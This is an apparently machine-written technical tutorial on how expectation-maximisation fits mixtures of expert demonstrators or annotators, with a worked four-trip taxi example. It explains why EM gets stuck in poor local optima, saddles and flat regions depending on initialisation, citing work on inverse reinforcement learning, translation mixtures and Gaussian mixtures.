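# Poor local optima and initialisation when expectation-maximisation fits mixtures of expert behaviour

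## Mixtures of expert behaviour and how EM fits them

Many machine-learning systems learn a task from demonstrations (recordings of people doing it) or from preference labels (people's judgements of which of two outputs is better). These people seldom all want the same thing. Taxi drivers in Porto take very different routes between the same two points, and *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) suggests this is because some passengers ask for a cheap trip and others for a quick one. A GPS log records the route but not the request, so a system learning from it has to deal with several *expert types*, or kinds of demonstrator or annotator, without knowing which type produced which trip.

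The simplest approach is to ignore the types and fit one policy, a rule for choosing actions, to all the trips. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the fitted policy may average the drivers' different choices. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) gives the example of a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, where the average of the two safe trajectories may hit the obstacle. If the action is a choice between roads, the single policy makes a weighted random choice at every junction, so many of its trips start as one kind of route and finish as another, even if no driver did this.

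One shared model can sometimes work reasonably well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a single set of road preferences to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the real one, but it matched at least 90% of the distance on only 53% of trips. Differences between drivers may account for part of the shortfall, but the model also used only 22 road features, so we can't tell from these figures how large that part is.

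A mixture model represents different types of demonstrator with K *components*, each with its own policy or reward function. Each component also has a *mixture weight*, the estimated share of demonstrators who belong to it. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit a mixture model. It alternates between computing the probability, under the current fit, that each component produced each demonstration, and refitting every component with the demonstrations weighted by those probabilities.

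### Trajectories, policies and the mixture likelihood

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, with states $s$, actions $a$, and transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state. A *trajectory* is one recorded run, $\tau=(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots)$. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and the expert tries to maximise the total over the run. Most work on mixtures assumes a linear reward, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists features such as road length or tolls and $\theta$ holds their weights. Planning computes a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

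If component $k$ has parameters $\theta_k$ and policy $\pi_k$, the probability of a trajectory under it is

$$p(\tau\mid\theta_k)=p_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

with $p_0$ the distribution of starting states. The mixture adds these up, weighted by the mixture weights $\rho_k$, which are non-negative and sum to one:

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,p(\tau\mid\theta_k),\qquad \ell(\Theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k).$$

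Here $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and parameters, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the $N$ demonstrations, the quantity to maximise. Software often minimises $-\ell$ instead, so "poor local minima" and "poor local maxima" refer to the same thing.

The formula assumes that a person has one type for each demonstration, fixed before the first action, and that every action in the trajectory follows from it.

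### Three kinds of component

The most direct component is a policy with adjustable parameters of its own, say a table of action probabilities or a neural network with a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ for each action:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{f_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

With a single component this is behavioural cloning, which *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) describes as supervised learning on state-action pairs, usually by maximum likelihood. It requires no planning and no model of the environment, which helps where states are continuous. By contrast, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which used EM with IRL to sort students by their learning behaviour, worked on 17 discrete features and could not extend to large continuous state spaces. However, a cloned policy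 has little information to guide it in states the experts never visited, whereas a reward function still applies there.

Reward-based components come in two common versions. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use a Boltzmann policy. From the reward weights they compute $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing in the same manner, and then set

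$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the expert picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. An average over actions with the same Boltzmann weights replaces the max in the usual recursion for $Q$ to keep the likelihood differentiable.

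The maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues puts probabilities on whole paths instead of on single actions:

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{c(\tau)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, $c(\tau)$ collects the environment's own probabilities and $Z(\theta)$ makes the total equal one. (When transitions are random, this form is an approximation.) The two versions can disagree even with the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths from A to B, two of which separate only after a shared first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third of the probability. The action-level model splits the probability at the first fork, so the path that goes its own way from the start gets 50% and the other two 25% each. In a mixture this carries over to the assignments, because a component's claim on a trip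 depends on how much probability it gives that trip.

For preference labels, the standard component is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the notation of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability that a person prefers output $y^+$ to output $y^-$ depends only on the difference in reward. Giving each component its own reward and letting both outputs answer a prompt $x$,

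$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,k)=\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+)-r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

When an annotator labels several pairs, the product of the terms for those pairs replaces $p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)$ in the mixture likelihood. What follows applies to both kinds of data.

### EM as repeated maximisation of a lower bound

The sum inside the logarithm makes $\ell$ hard to maximise. If the data included each driver's type, the sum would reduce to one term and the problem would separate into K ordinary fits. EM instead maximises a lower bound on $\ell$ that does separate in this way.

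Take, for each demonstration, any positive numbers $q_{i1},\dots,q_{iK}$ that sum to one. Multiply and divide by them inside the sum, then apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log\sum_k q_{ik}\,\frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{q_{ik}}\;\ge\;\sum_k q_{ik}\log\frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{q_{ik}}.$$

Write $F(q,\Theta)$ for the right-hand side summed over all demonstrations. It never exceeds $\ell(\Theta)$. The two are equal when the fraction is the same for every $k$, since an average of identical numbers loses nothing, and that happens for exactly one choice of $q$:

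$$u_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. $u_{ik}$ is the *responsibility* of component $k$ for demonstration $i$, the probability under the current fit that $k$ produced it. The E-step computes all the responsibilities. For policy components, the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel from the fraction, so the E-step needs only the product of the action probabilities. For maximum-entropy components, the factor $c(\tau_i)$ cancels but $Z(\theta_k)$ stays, because it differs between components. For preference data, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, prove the same bound and the same condition for equality with Bradley–Terry terms in place of trajectory probabilities.

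The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and maximises $F$ over the parameters. The logarithm now acts on each component separately, which gives

$$\rho_k\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_i u_{ik},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\arg\max_\theta\sum_i u_{ik}\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta).$$

So the new mixture weight is the average responsibility, and each component solves an ordinary single-expert problem on weighted data. What that problem looks like depends on the component:

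- For a table of action probabilities, the answer is a weighted frequency: the responsibility-weighted count of action $a$ in state $s$, divided by the weighted count of visits to $s$. A neural-network policy takes gradient steps on the weighted cloning loss.
- For a Boltzmann policy, gradient ascent adjusts the reward weights, with a fresh round of planning for each new $\theta$.
- For a maximum-entropy component, the gradient is $\sum_i u_{ik}\big(\phi(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}[\phi(\tau)]\big)$. It vanishes when the features the component expects to see equal the weighted average of those in the demonstrations.
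- For a Bradley–Terry reward that is linear in features, the M-step is a weighted logistic regression on feature differences.

The guarantee about the likelihood now takes one line. Let $\Theta$ be the current parameters, $u$ their responsibilities and $\Theta'$ the result of the M-step. Then

$$\ell(\Theta')\;\ge\;F(u,\Theta')\;\ge\;F(u,\Theta)\;=\;\ell(\Theta).$$

The left inequality holds because $F$ is always a lower bound, the middle one because the M-step maximised $F$, and the equality because the E-step made the bound exact. The argument also works for any $\Theta'$ that does not lower $F$, even if it does not maximise it. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) prove this more general result in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, under the name generalised EM. This matters in practice because a reward fit by gradient ascent rarely reaches its exact optimum. However,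 the condition is easy to break. The single-expert routine of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues begins from random reward weights, so a program that calls it afresh in every M-step keeps the guarantee only if the new weights score at least as well as the old ones.

### Soft and hard assignments, and what counts as one item

The procedure so far is *soft* EM, in which every demonstration contributes to every component in proportion to its responsibilities. *Hard* EM assigns each demonstration entirely to its most likely component, $z_i=\arg\max_k\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)$, and refits each component to the demonstrations assigned to it. K-means clustering is hard EM for round Gaussian clusters of equal size and weight. Hard EM takes less computation because each trajectory enters one fit instead of K. It never decreases the sum $\sum_i\log\rho_{z_i}p(\tau_i\mid\theta_{z_i})$, which lies below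 $\ell$, but it can decrease $\ell$ itself from one round to the next.

On long trajectories, soft EM can behave almost identically to hard EM. Suppose one of two equally weighted components gives each observed action 1.1 times the probability that the other does. After 60 actions, its likelihood is about 300 times the other's, and its responsibility for the trajectory is 0.997.

Preference data behave the same way when the item is an annotator. Suppose two equally weighted components assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to each of an annotator's choices. After one label, the first component has a responsibility of 0.64, and after ten such labels it has 0.996. Bohne and colleagues instead compute responsibilities for each preference pair, which suits data where the type varies with the task or prompt, but each assignment then depends on a single comparison.

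Some models let the intention change within a trajectory, so the item assigned to an intention is a single time step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models the switches with a Markov chain, in which the current intention depends on the previous one. Its E-step uses the Baum–Welch algorithm, which computes the probability of each intention at each step by passing forwards and backwards along the trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the chain with a small recurrent network that takes the history as input and outputs a weight for each intention at each step. The responsibility is that weight times the probability of the observed action under that intention, normalised. Such models suit a mouse that looks for water and then heads home, but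 each assignment has less evidence behind it because the trajectory is no longer assigned as a single block.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose a log holds four taxi trips. Each trip passes three junctions, where the driver takes either the main road (M) or a side street (S). The trips are MMM, MMS, SSS and SSS. The mixture has two component policies. At every junction, component 1 takes the main road with probability $p_1$, and component 2 takes it with probability $p_2$. EM starts from $p_1=0.6$, $p_2=0.4$ and equal mixture weights.

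The trip MMM has probability $0.6^3=0.216$ under component 1 and $0.4^3=0.064$ under component 2, so the responsibility of component 1 is $0.216/0.280=0.771$. We calculate the responsibilities for the other trips in the same way.

| Trip | Probability under component 1 | Probability under component 2 | Responsibility of component 1 | The same after one full iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.771 | 0.949 |
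| MMS | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.600 | 0.756 |
| SSS | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.229 | 0.078 |
| SSS | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.229 | 0.078 |

In the M-step, the responsibilities of component 1 add up to 1.829 trips, so its mixture weight becomes $1.829/4=0.457$, and that of component 2 becomes 0.543. Those 1.829 trips contain 5.486 junctions, at which drivers took the main road $3\times0.771+2\times0.600=3.514$ times. Hence $p_1=3.514/5.486=0.641$. The same calculation for component 2 gives $p_2=1.486/6.514=0.228$. The two probabilities are now further apart, and the responsibilities from the next E-step, in the last column, are closer to 0 or 1.

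The total log-likelihood rises from −8.02 to −7.10, but not every trip becomes more likely. Under the mixture, the probability of SSS rises from 0.140 to 0.271, while that of MMS falls from 0.120 to 0.089. The best single policy takes the main road at 5 junctions in 12 and has a log-likelihood of −8.15. Drivers who followed it would mix main roads and side streets on 73% of their trips, compared with 25% in the log.

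Hard EM from the same start puts MMM and MMS in component 1 and both SSS trips in component 2. One refit gives $p_1=5/6$ and $p_2=0$, with a log-likelihood of −5.47, well above that of soft EM after the same number of steps. But component 2 now gives zero probability to any trip that uses a main road, based on only two trips.

### From incomplete data to several intentions

Dempster and colleagues named EM in 1977, but they acknowledge that others had already proposed the method many times for special problems, including Hartley in 1958 for count data, and that Baum and colleagues had proved the likelihood result for a special case in 1970. The 1977 paper gave the general form for any model with unobserved variables, and it lists finite mixtures among its examples. It also shows that the speed of EM near a solution depends on the share of information lost because part of the data is missing.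 In a mixture, the missing part is the type labels. When the expert types behave alike, the demonstrations reveal little about the labels, and EM slows down.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced EM to IRL in 2011. Their algorithm starts from random mixture weights and random reward weights, and the M-step fits each component's Boltzmann policy by weighted maximum likelihood. In their first test, two experts supplied a total of 12 trajectories across a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The researchers set K to 5 to allow more components than experts. After ten iterations, trajectories that clearly belonged to one expert were assigned to that expert, while responsibility for ambiguous ones was spread over several components. The five components represented two distinct policies, with three duplicates.

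Babeş-Vroman and colleagues count this as a success, which it was for their purpose. To act on a new trajectory, their learner averages the component rewards, weighted by the probability that each component produced that trajectory. Copies of a component split its probability, so the average doesn't change. Anyone who wanted to count the kinds of expert would have had to compare the policies by hand, as the researchers did.

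The harder test used a simulated highway, on which a human subject drove in four styles: safe, "student" (avoids collisions but does not mind leaving the road), "demolition" (hits every car but stays on the road) and "nasty" (hits every car and does not mind leaving the road). The learner then received a new trajectory in the student style and had to drive well by that style's standards. EM with a likelihood-based M-step did better than both learning from the new trajectory alone and pooling all four styles as if they came from one expert.

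Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the highway experiment with 12 trajectories of 60 steps each and K set to 5, averaging the results over ten runs. The measure is the value lost relative to the student's own policy, so lower is better. Fitting a single reward to everyone lost 1.45. EM lost 0.32 with a maximum-likelihood M-step and 0.44 with a maximum-entropy M-step. With four other IRL methods in the M-step, EM lost between 1.50 and 1.78, which is worse than the single-reward fit. The likely reason, from the derivation, is that methods with a different objective, such as matching the expert's average features, need not raise $F$, so an iteration is not guaranteed to improve the mixture. The experiment shows that clustering by EM can be worse than not clustering, but one small domain is weak evidence for this explanation.

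Later work has kept the same outline but changed the components. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) describe two other families of methods alongside EM. Bayesian methods can infer the number of types but need much more computation, and deep generative methods learn rewards with neural networks. They note that EM methods typically need K in advance and depend on well-chosen features. EM has also been applied to language models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes EM-DPO, a method that learns the distribution of user types together with a policy for each type. Vroman points out that although the likelihood never falls under EM, in most settings it can converge to a local maximum instead of the global one. All these versions of EM inherit this drawback from the 1977 algorithm.

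## Where EM can stop, and why early assignments persist

Each round of EM leaves the likelihood at least as high as before, but the likelihood can still level off far below that of the best fit. Where it levels off depends on the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. A *stationary point* is a fit at which all these slopes are zero.

The lower bound $F(u,\cdot)$ touches $\ell$ at the current parameters $\Theta$. The gap between the two is smallest there, so it has zero slope, and the two functions share a gradient:

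$$\nabla\ell(\Theta)=\nabla_{\Theta'}F(u,\Theta')\big|_{\Theta'=\Theta}.$$

If this gradient is not zero, a small step along it raises $F$, so the M-step improves the likelihood. If the gradient is zero, the current parameters may already maximise $F$, in which case EM returns them unchanged. A distant fit may have a much higher likelihood, but $F$ can lie far below $\ell$ there, so maximising $F$ may not move the parameters towards it.

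Wu (1983) proved in *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm* that, under regularity conditions, every limit point of an EM run is a stationary point of the likelihood. Vaida (2005) showed in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms* that the run converges to one such point if the M-step has a unique maximiser and the stationary points are isolated. Mixtures can violate the second condition because, when two components are identical, any split of their joint mixture weight gives the same likelihood, so the solutions form a line.

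### The places where a run can end

| Where EM is | Gradient | Effect of small changes | What EM does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | Zero | None helps, and no distant fit is better | Stays |
| Poor local optimum | Zero | None helps, but a distant fit is better | Stays |
| Saddle point | Zero | Some raise the likelihood and others lower it | Stays if it lands there exactly, but usually leaves if it is slightly off |
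| Near-flat region | Tiny | The best ones help very little | Can move so slowly that it seems to have finished |
| Component with zero weight | Can be non-zero | Giving the component some weight may help | Keeps the weight at zero |

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, give an example simple enough to plot. Half the data come from a Gaussian centred at −4 and half from one centred at 4, both with unit variance, and only the two centres are fitted. The likelihood has two global maxima, (−4, 4) and (4, −4), which differ only in how the components are numbered. It has a saddle at (0, 0), where the components coincide. If one centre is at 0 and the other is very far away, the gradient is small but never zero. This example has no poor local optima, but Jin and colleagues prove that they can occur with three or more components.

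The stationary point EM reaches depends on where it starts. In a missing-data example from Vaida, the unknown is a correlation, and the likelihood has two equal maxima, at about 0.58 and −0.58, and a saddle at zero. EM converges to the maximum with the same sign as its starting value, or to the saddle if it starts at exactly zero. EM doesn't always go to the nearest stationary point. Vaida cites a 1993 example by Arslan, Constable and Kent in which it overshoots and can even converge to a local minimum of the likelihood.

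A zero weight is different because EM can hold it there even where the likelihood has a slope. The weight update from the M-step is the same as

$$\rho_k\leftarrow\rho_k\cdot\frac1N\sum_i\frac{p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{p(\tau_i)}.$$

EM updates each mixture weight by multiplying it by an average likelihood ratio, so a weight of zero stays at zero even if that ratio is above one. Soft EM shrinks a weight gradually, and the weight reaches exactly zero only in the limit or through rounding. Hard EM can set a weight to zero in one iteration, when the component is not the most likely choice for any demonstration. The M-step then has no data for that component, and the programmer has to decide what happens to it.

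Most programs stop when the likelihood improves by less than some threshold, which can happen at any of these points. Perturbing the parameters slightly and continuing EM helps to identify a saddle, because the likelihood starts to climb again, whereas EM returns to the same point if it was at a poor local optimum.

### Identical starts and tiny differences

Suppose all components start with the same parameters. Then $p(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)$ is the same for every $k$ and cancels from the responsibility, which leaves $u_{ik}=\rho_k$. The average responsibility is again $\rho_k$, so the mixture weights do not change. Each component's M-step maximises

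$$\rho_k\sum_i\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta),$$

and the factor $\rho_k$ makes no difference to where the maximum lies. Every component therefore gets the same answer, the best single policy for the pooled data, and the next round starts from identical components again. Unequal mixture weights don't help.

With the four taxi trips used earlier (MMM, MMS, SSS and SSS), starting at $p_1=p_2=0.5$ gives 5/12 for both components after one round, and the log-likelihood stays at −8.15 from then on. In hard EM, every trip is a tie from this start. If the program breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered component, component 1 gets all the trips and component 2 gets none.

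The argument assumes that the M-step makes the same update to identical components. Training each neural network with its own random seed or batches unintentionally makes the components differ. EM-DPO starts its components as copies of one model, so it also needs something to make them differ.

A very small difference is enough if the data really contain several types. Set the two taxi components at $p+d/2$ and $p-d/2$, with equal weights and $p=5/12$. For a trip with $m$ main roads out of $n=3$ junctions, the log-odds in favour of component 1 are approximately

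$$d\,\frac{m-np}{p(1-p)}.$$

Trips with more main roads than average lean slightly towards component 1, so its refit moves up, while component 2 moves down. Working this through the M-step, the new difference is

$$d_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{np(1-p)}\,d.$$

The numerator, 1.69, is the variance of the main-road counts between trips. The denominator, 0.73, is the variance a single policy would produce. The difference therefore grows by a factor of 2.3 per round, and a difference of one in a million passes 0.1 after 14 rounds. If all drivers followed the same policy, the factor would be close to one and the components would not be expected to separate.

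For Gaussian components of unit variance, the factor is the variance of the data along the direction in which the centres differ, which is 17 in the example with centres at −4 and 4. The curvature formula in Chen and Xi (2020), *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, leads to the same condition. Moving two coincident components apart raises the likelihood when the data vary more in that direction than a single component does.

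The initial difference between two components often decides only how they are numbered, but with three or more components it can decide which types share a component. Differences between components grow fastest along the direction with the most variation, so the components first spread out along it, in proportions that come from the random start. If two of three components begin on the same side, they tend to move towards the same group of types, leaving the third to cover the rest.

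### Why long trajectories make early assignments stick

The process that breaks the tie also preserves mistakes. A component with a high responsibility for some trips is fitted more closely to those trips in the M-step, so its responsibility for them rises further in the next E-step. In the taxi example, component 1's responsibility for the trip MMM rose after one iteration, although there was no new data about the driver. This is how EM improves an early grouping that is right, but it also reinforces one that is wrong.

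Long trajectories strengthen this effect because they make soft EM's assignments almost as firm as those of hard EM. If one component's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.1 per decision, the odds in its favour after 100 decisions are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. A hundred such trajectories together contribute less than half a percent of one trajectory's weight to the other component's refit.

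As an example of how a bad grouping survives, suppose three equally common types of driver take the main road at 90%, 70% and 10% of junctions. EM has put the first two types in component 1, with a main-road probability of 0.8, and components 2 and 3 are both at 0.1. With 100 junctions per trip, giving each type its own component would raise the log-likelihood of trips by the first two types by about 2.5 per trip on average. For that to happen, component 2 or 3 has to move towards the 70% drivers, which requires some responsibility for their trips. Each of these components has an average responsibility for those trips of about 1.6% with ten junctions per trip, but less than one in a hundred million with a hundred junctions.

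Jin and colleagues prove an exact version of this for Gaussians on a line. Suppose the true centres form two groups separated by more than 40 times a group's radius, and each group starts with at least one fitted centre. Then the number of fitted centres in each group never changes. If one group has three true centres and the other has one, EM started with two fitted centres in each group can never reach the correct solution. Distant data do affect a fitted centre, but their influence shrinks exponentially with distance and is outweighed by that of nearby data.

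For two unit-variance Gaussians whose centres are $\Delta$ apart, the expected log-likelihood difference is $\Delta^2/2$, so a difference of 10 corresponds to centres about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Real expert types are seldom this far apart on a single decision, but $\Delta$ grows with the square root of the number of decisions in a trajectory. Longer recordings therefore identify each expert's type more reliably once the components are right, but they also make it harder for EM to leave a wrong grouping.

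These odds also assume that decisions within a trajectory are independent given the state and the component. If a driver avoids one street all day for a reason outside the model, EM counts each avoidance as separate evidence, and the responsibilities become too confident. To counter this, some methods deliberately assign part of each trajectory's weight to the other components.

### Flexible networks and the first batch

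A large neural policy could make the problem worse by memorising the trajectories it is first assigned. Suppose two networks predict new trajectories equally well, but one has trained on a particular trajectory and gives its actions a typical probability of 0.9, while the other gives them 0.6. Over 100 decisions, the odds are about $e^{40}$ to 1 in favour of the network that trained on it, and the E-step can't distinguish this advantage from a real match in type.

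The closest direct evidence comes from machine translation, where a translated sentence corresponds to a demonstration and each word to a decision. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019), Shen, Ott and colleagues trained mixtures of three neural English-to-German translators, hoping that each would learn a different style. They varied how often the program updated the responsibilities and whether the components shared a decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation. The table gives their averages over five random seeds for soft EM with equal weights. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. The last column gives BLEU between the components' own translations, so a value near 100 means they are almost identical.

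| Responsibilities updated | Decoder | BLEU of the three components | Similarity between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every gradient step | Separate | 25.8, 0.6, 0.0 | 3.5 |
| After every gradient step | Shared | 25.8, 25.2, 22.8 | 61.6 |
| Once per pass through the data | Separate | 25.3, 23.5, 22.9 | 48.0 |
| Once per pass through the data | Shared | 25.7, 25.5, 25.3 | 91.7 |

In the first row, one component got slightly ahead, took almost all the data and left the other two practically untrained. Shen and colleagues call this the "rich gets richer" effect. In the last row, the components barely differ. Shen and colleagues suspect that the shared decoder trained for too long on the initial random responsibilities, so the small part of the network that distinguishes the components never learned anything useful.

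The third row counts against a simple version of the memorisation argument. Separate networks trained for a full pass on random initial responsibilities, and all three still became useful. However, a network can memorise little in a single pass through 4.5 million sentence pairs. None of these runs trained the components to convergence between updates, which is when memorisation should be most harmful. Memorisation could plausibly trap EM in its first grouping, but these experiments do not test that.

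Shen and colleagues also found that components become different only when their assignments are consistent. Even at a rate of 0.1, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, changed the most likely component for 42% of sentences at the start of training. With dropout in both the E-step and the M-step, the similarity between components was 98.5. Turning it off only in the E-step reduced similarity to 61.6. Adding noise to the assignments is therefore not a safe remedy by itself, because the feedback that preserves a bad grouping is also necessary for a good one.

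### The gradient form of EM and the role of saddle points

When the full M-step is too expensive, a program can take a single gradient step on $F$ instead:

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+s\sum_i u_{ik}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta)\big|_{\theta=\theta_k},$$

where $s$ is the step size. This is the gradient form of EM, which Jin and colleagues call first-order EM. Since $F$ and $\ell$ have the same gradient at the current parameters, it is ordinary gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. It resembles what happens with neural policies and learned rewards more closely than textbook EM does, because their M-steps usually consist of a few gradient steps. Mixture weights need separate treatment, since a plain gradient step may make them negative or change their sum. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, solve for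 the weights almost exactly in each round and take gradient steps only on the centres.

For Gaussians with equal, fixed weights, full EM moves a centre to the responsibility-weighted mean of the data. The gradient form, with the gradient averaged over the data, moves it a fraction of that distance equal to $s$ times the component's average responsibility. With $s=0.5$ and an average responsibility of one third, the fraction is one sixth. Near the saddle in the example with centres at −4 and 4, a tiny difference grows by a factor of 17 per round under full EM, but only by 1.8 under the gradient form with $s=0.1$.

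Jin and colleagues used the gradient form to ask whether saddles explain EM's failures. They define a strict saddle as a stationary point from which the likelihood curves upwards in at least one direction. Their theorem assumes equally weighted spherical Gaussians with unit variance, unlimited data, initial centres drawn independently at random from the true mixture, and a constant $s$ between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the gradient form converges to a stationary point and has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle.

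The proof builds on *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), which established the corresponding result for gradient descent in general. Jin and colleagues first show that the update's matrix of derivatives is invertible everywhere, so the update never shrinks a region of parameter space to zero volume. A theorem from dynamical systems then implies that the starts leading to strict saddles form a set of zero volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. A random draw from a continuous distribution misses such a set with probability one. The identical start from earlier belongs to this set, so it can fail every time even though random starts avoid the same saddle.

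For some well-separated mixtures with many components, Jin and colleagues also prove that EM from a random start nearly always ends far below the best likelihood, even in its gradient form. They conclude that poor local optima are the most likely cause, since strict saddles are ruled out. The theorem leaves a small gap, because a stationary point can be flat to second order without being a maximum. But if the conclusion is right, running EM for longer or slightly perturbing its estimates will not fix these failures, and EM will need a different starting point.

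The theorem also gives no limit on how long the escape takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) describes some functions for which gradient descent from a random start needs a time exponential in the number of dimensions to leave saddles. Near-flat regions cause similar delays. In *Toward Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024), Xu, Fazel and Du fitted three or more components to data from a single Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Chen and Xi had shown that this problem has only one stationary point, with every component at the true centre. Yet if two components start on opposite sides of the centre, each $12\sqrt d$ away, and the rest start at the centre, at least one component remains $10\sqrt d$ or more away for $e^d/(30s)$ steps, where $s$ is the step size. With 20 dimensions and a step size of 0.1, that is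 about 160 million steps.

This delay comes from the gradient form, because the stray component has almost no responsibility for any data and its gradient is therefore almost zero. Full EM divides by the total responsibility, and a direct calculation shows that it would bring the component about halfway back in the first round. Duplicated components also slow the gradient form because, according to *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026), they produce flat directions that gradient descent crosses slowly.

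For standard EM, Jin and colleagues only conjecture that random starts avoid strict saddles, because their proof uses properties that the full M-step lacks. Results for two components support the conjecture. *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (2018) studies two groups whose data follow opposite linear trends. In this model, the only local maxima are the correct solutions, and the saddles lie at right angles to the true direction. A random start in many dimensions is also nearly at right angles to the true direction, but the number of rounds EM needs to leave that region grows only logarithmically.

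*Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) describes a similar detour for two Gaussians centred at opposite points. In one dimension, any non-zero start leads EM close to the true centres. In many dimensions, a random start has little overlap with the true direction, and EM can first move towards zero, where the two components coincide, before it separates them. A run that stops during this phase can return two nearly identical components that a few more rounds would have separated.

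## What the poor solutions look like

When EM converges to a poor local optimum, one component usually covers several expert types and behaves like their average, while two or more other components share a single type. The clearest results concern mixtures of Gaussians, where each type is a cloud of points around a true centre and each component has a fitted centre. Mathematicians have proved that such fits exist for these mixtures, and that poor optima take almost no other form when the types are far enough apart.

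### Three Gaussians on a line

Jin and colleagues constructed the basic example from three equally weighted Gaussians with unit variance. Two true centres are at $-R$ and $R$, and the third is far to the right, at $\gamma R$ with $\gamma$ large. The mixture weights stay fixed at one third, so EM adjusts only the three fitted centres. The data are unlimited, so the objective is the population likelihood.

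If one fitted centre is at 0 and the other two are at $\gamma R$, the centre at 0 has to cover the data around both $-R$ and $R$, while the other two split the remaining data. Moving one of the duplicates to the left-hand group would improve the fit, but the likelihood falls before it rises.

To prove this, Jin and colleagues define a region of parameter space where the first fitted centre is at or below $\gamma R/3$ and the other two are at or above $2\gamma R/3$. The correct solution lies outside this region because it needs two centres on the left. They then compare the fit $(0,\gamma R,\gamma R)$ with the best fits on the region's boundary as $\gamma$ grows. The table gives the limits of the average log-likelihood, omitting a constant shared by all fits.

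| Fit | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| One centre at 0, two at $\gamma R$ | $-R^2/3-1/2+(\ln 2)/3$ |
| Best fit with the first centre at $\gamma R/3$ | $-\infty$ |
| Best fit with one duplicate at $2\gamma R/3$ | $-R^2/3-1/2$ |

In the second row, every fitted centre is extremely far from the data on the left. In the third row, the duplicate is too far from either group to explain any data. The points around $\gamma R$ then get their probability from one component instead of two, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln 2$ for each point in that third of the data, or by an average of 0.23 nats (units of natural log-likelihood) over all data points. Moving a duplicate infinitely far to the right lowers it by the same amount.

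The likelihood is therefore lower everywhere on the boundary than at one point inside, so its maximum over the region is in the interior. That point is a local maximum but not the global one. By continuity, the argument also holds for large enough finite $\gamma$.

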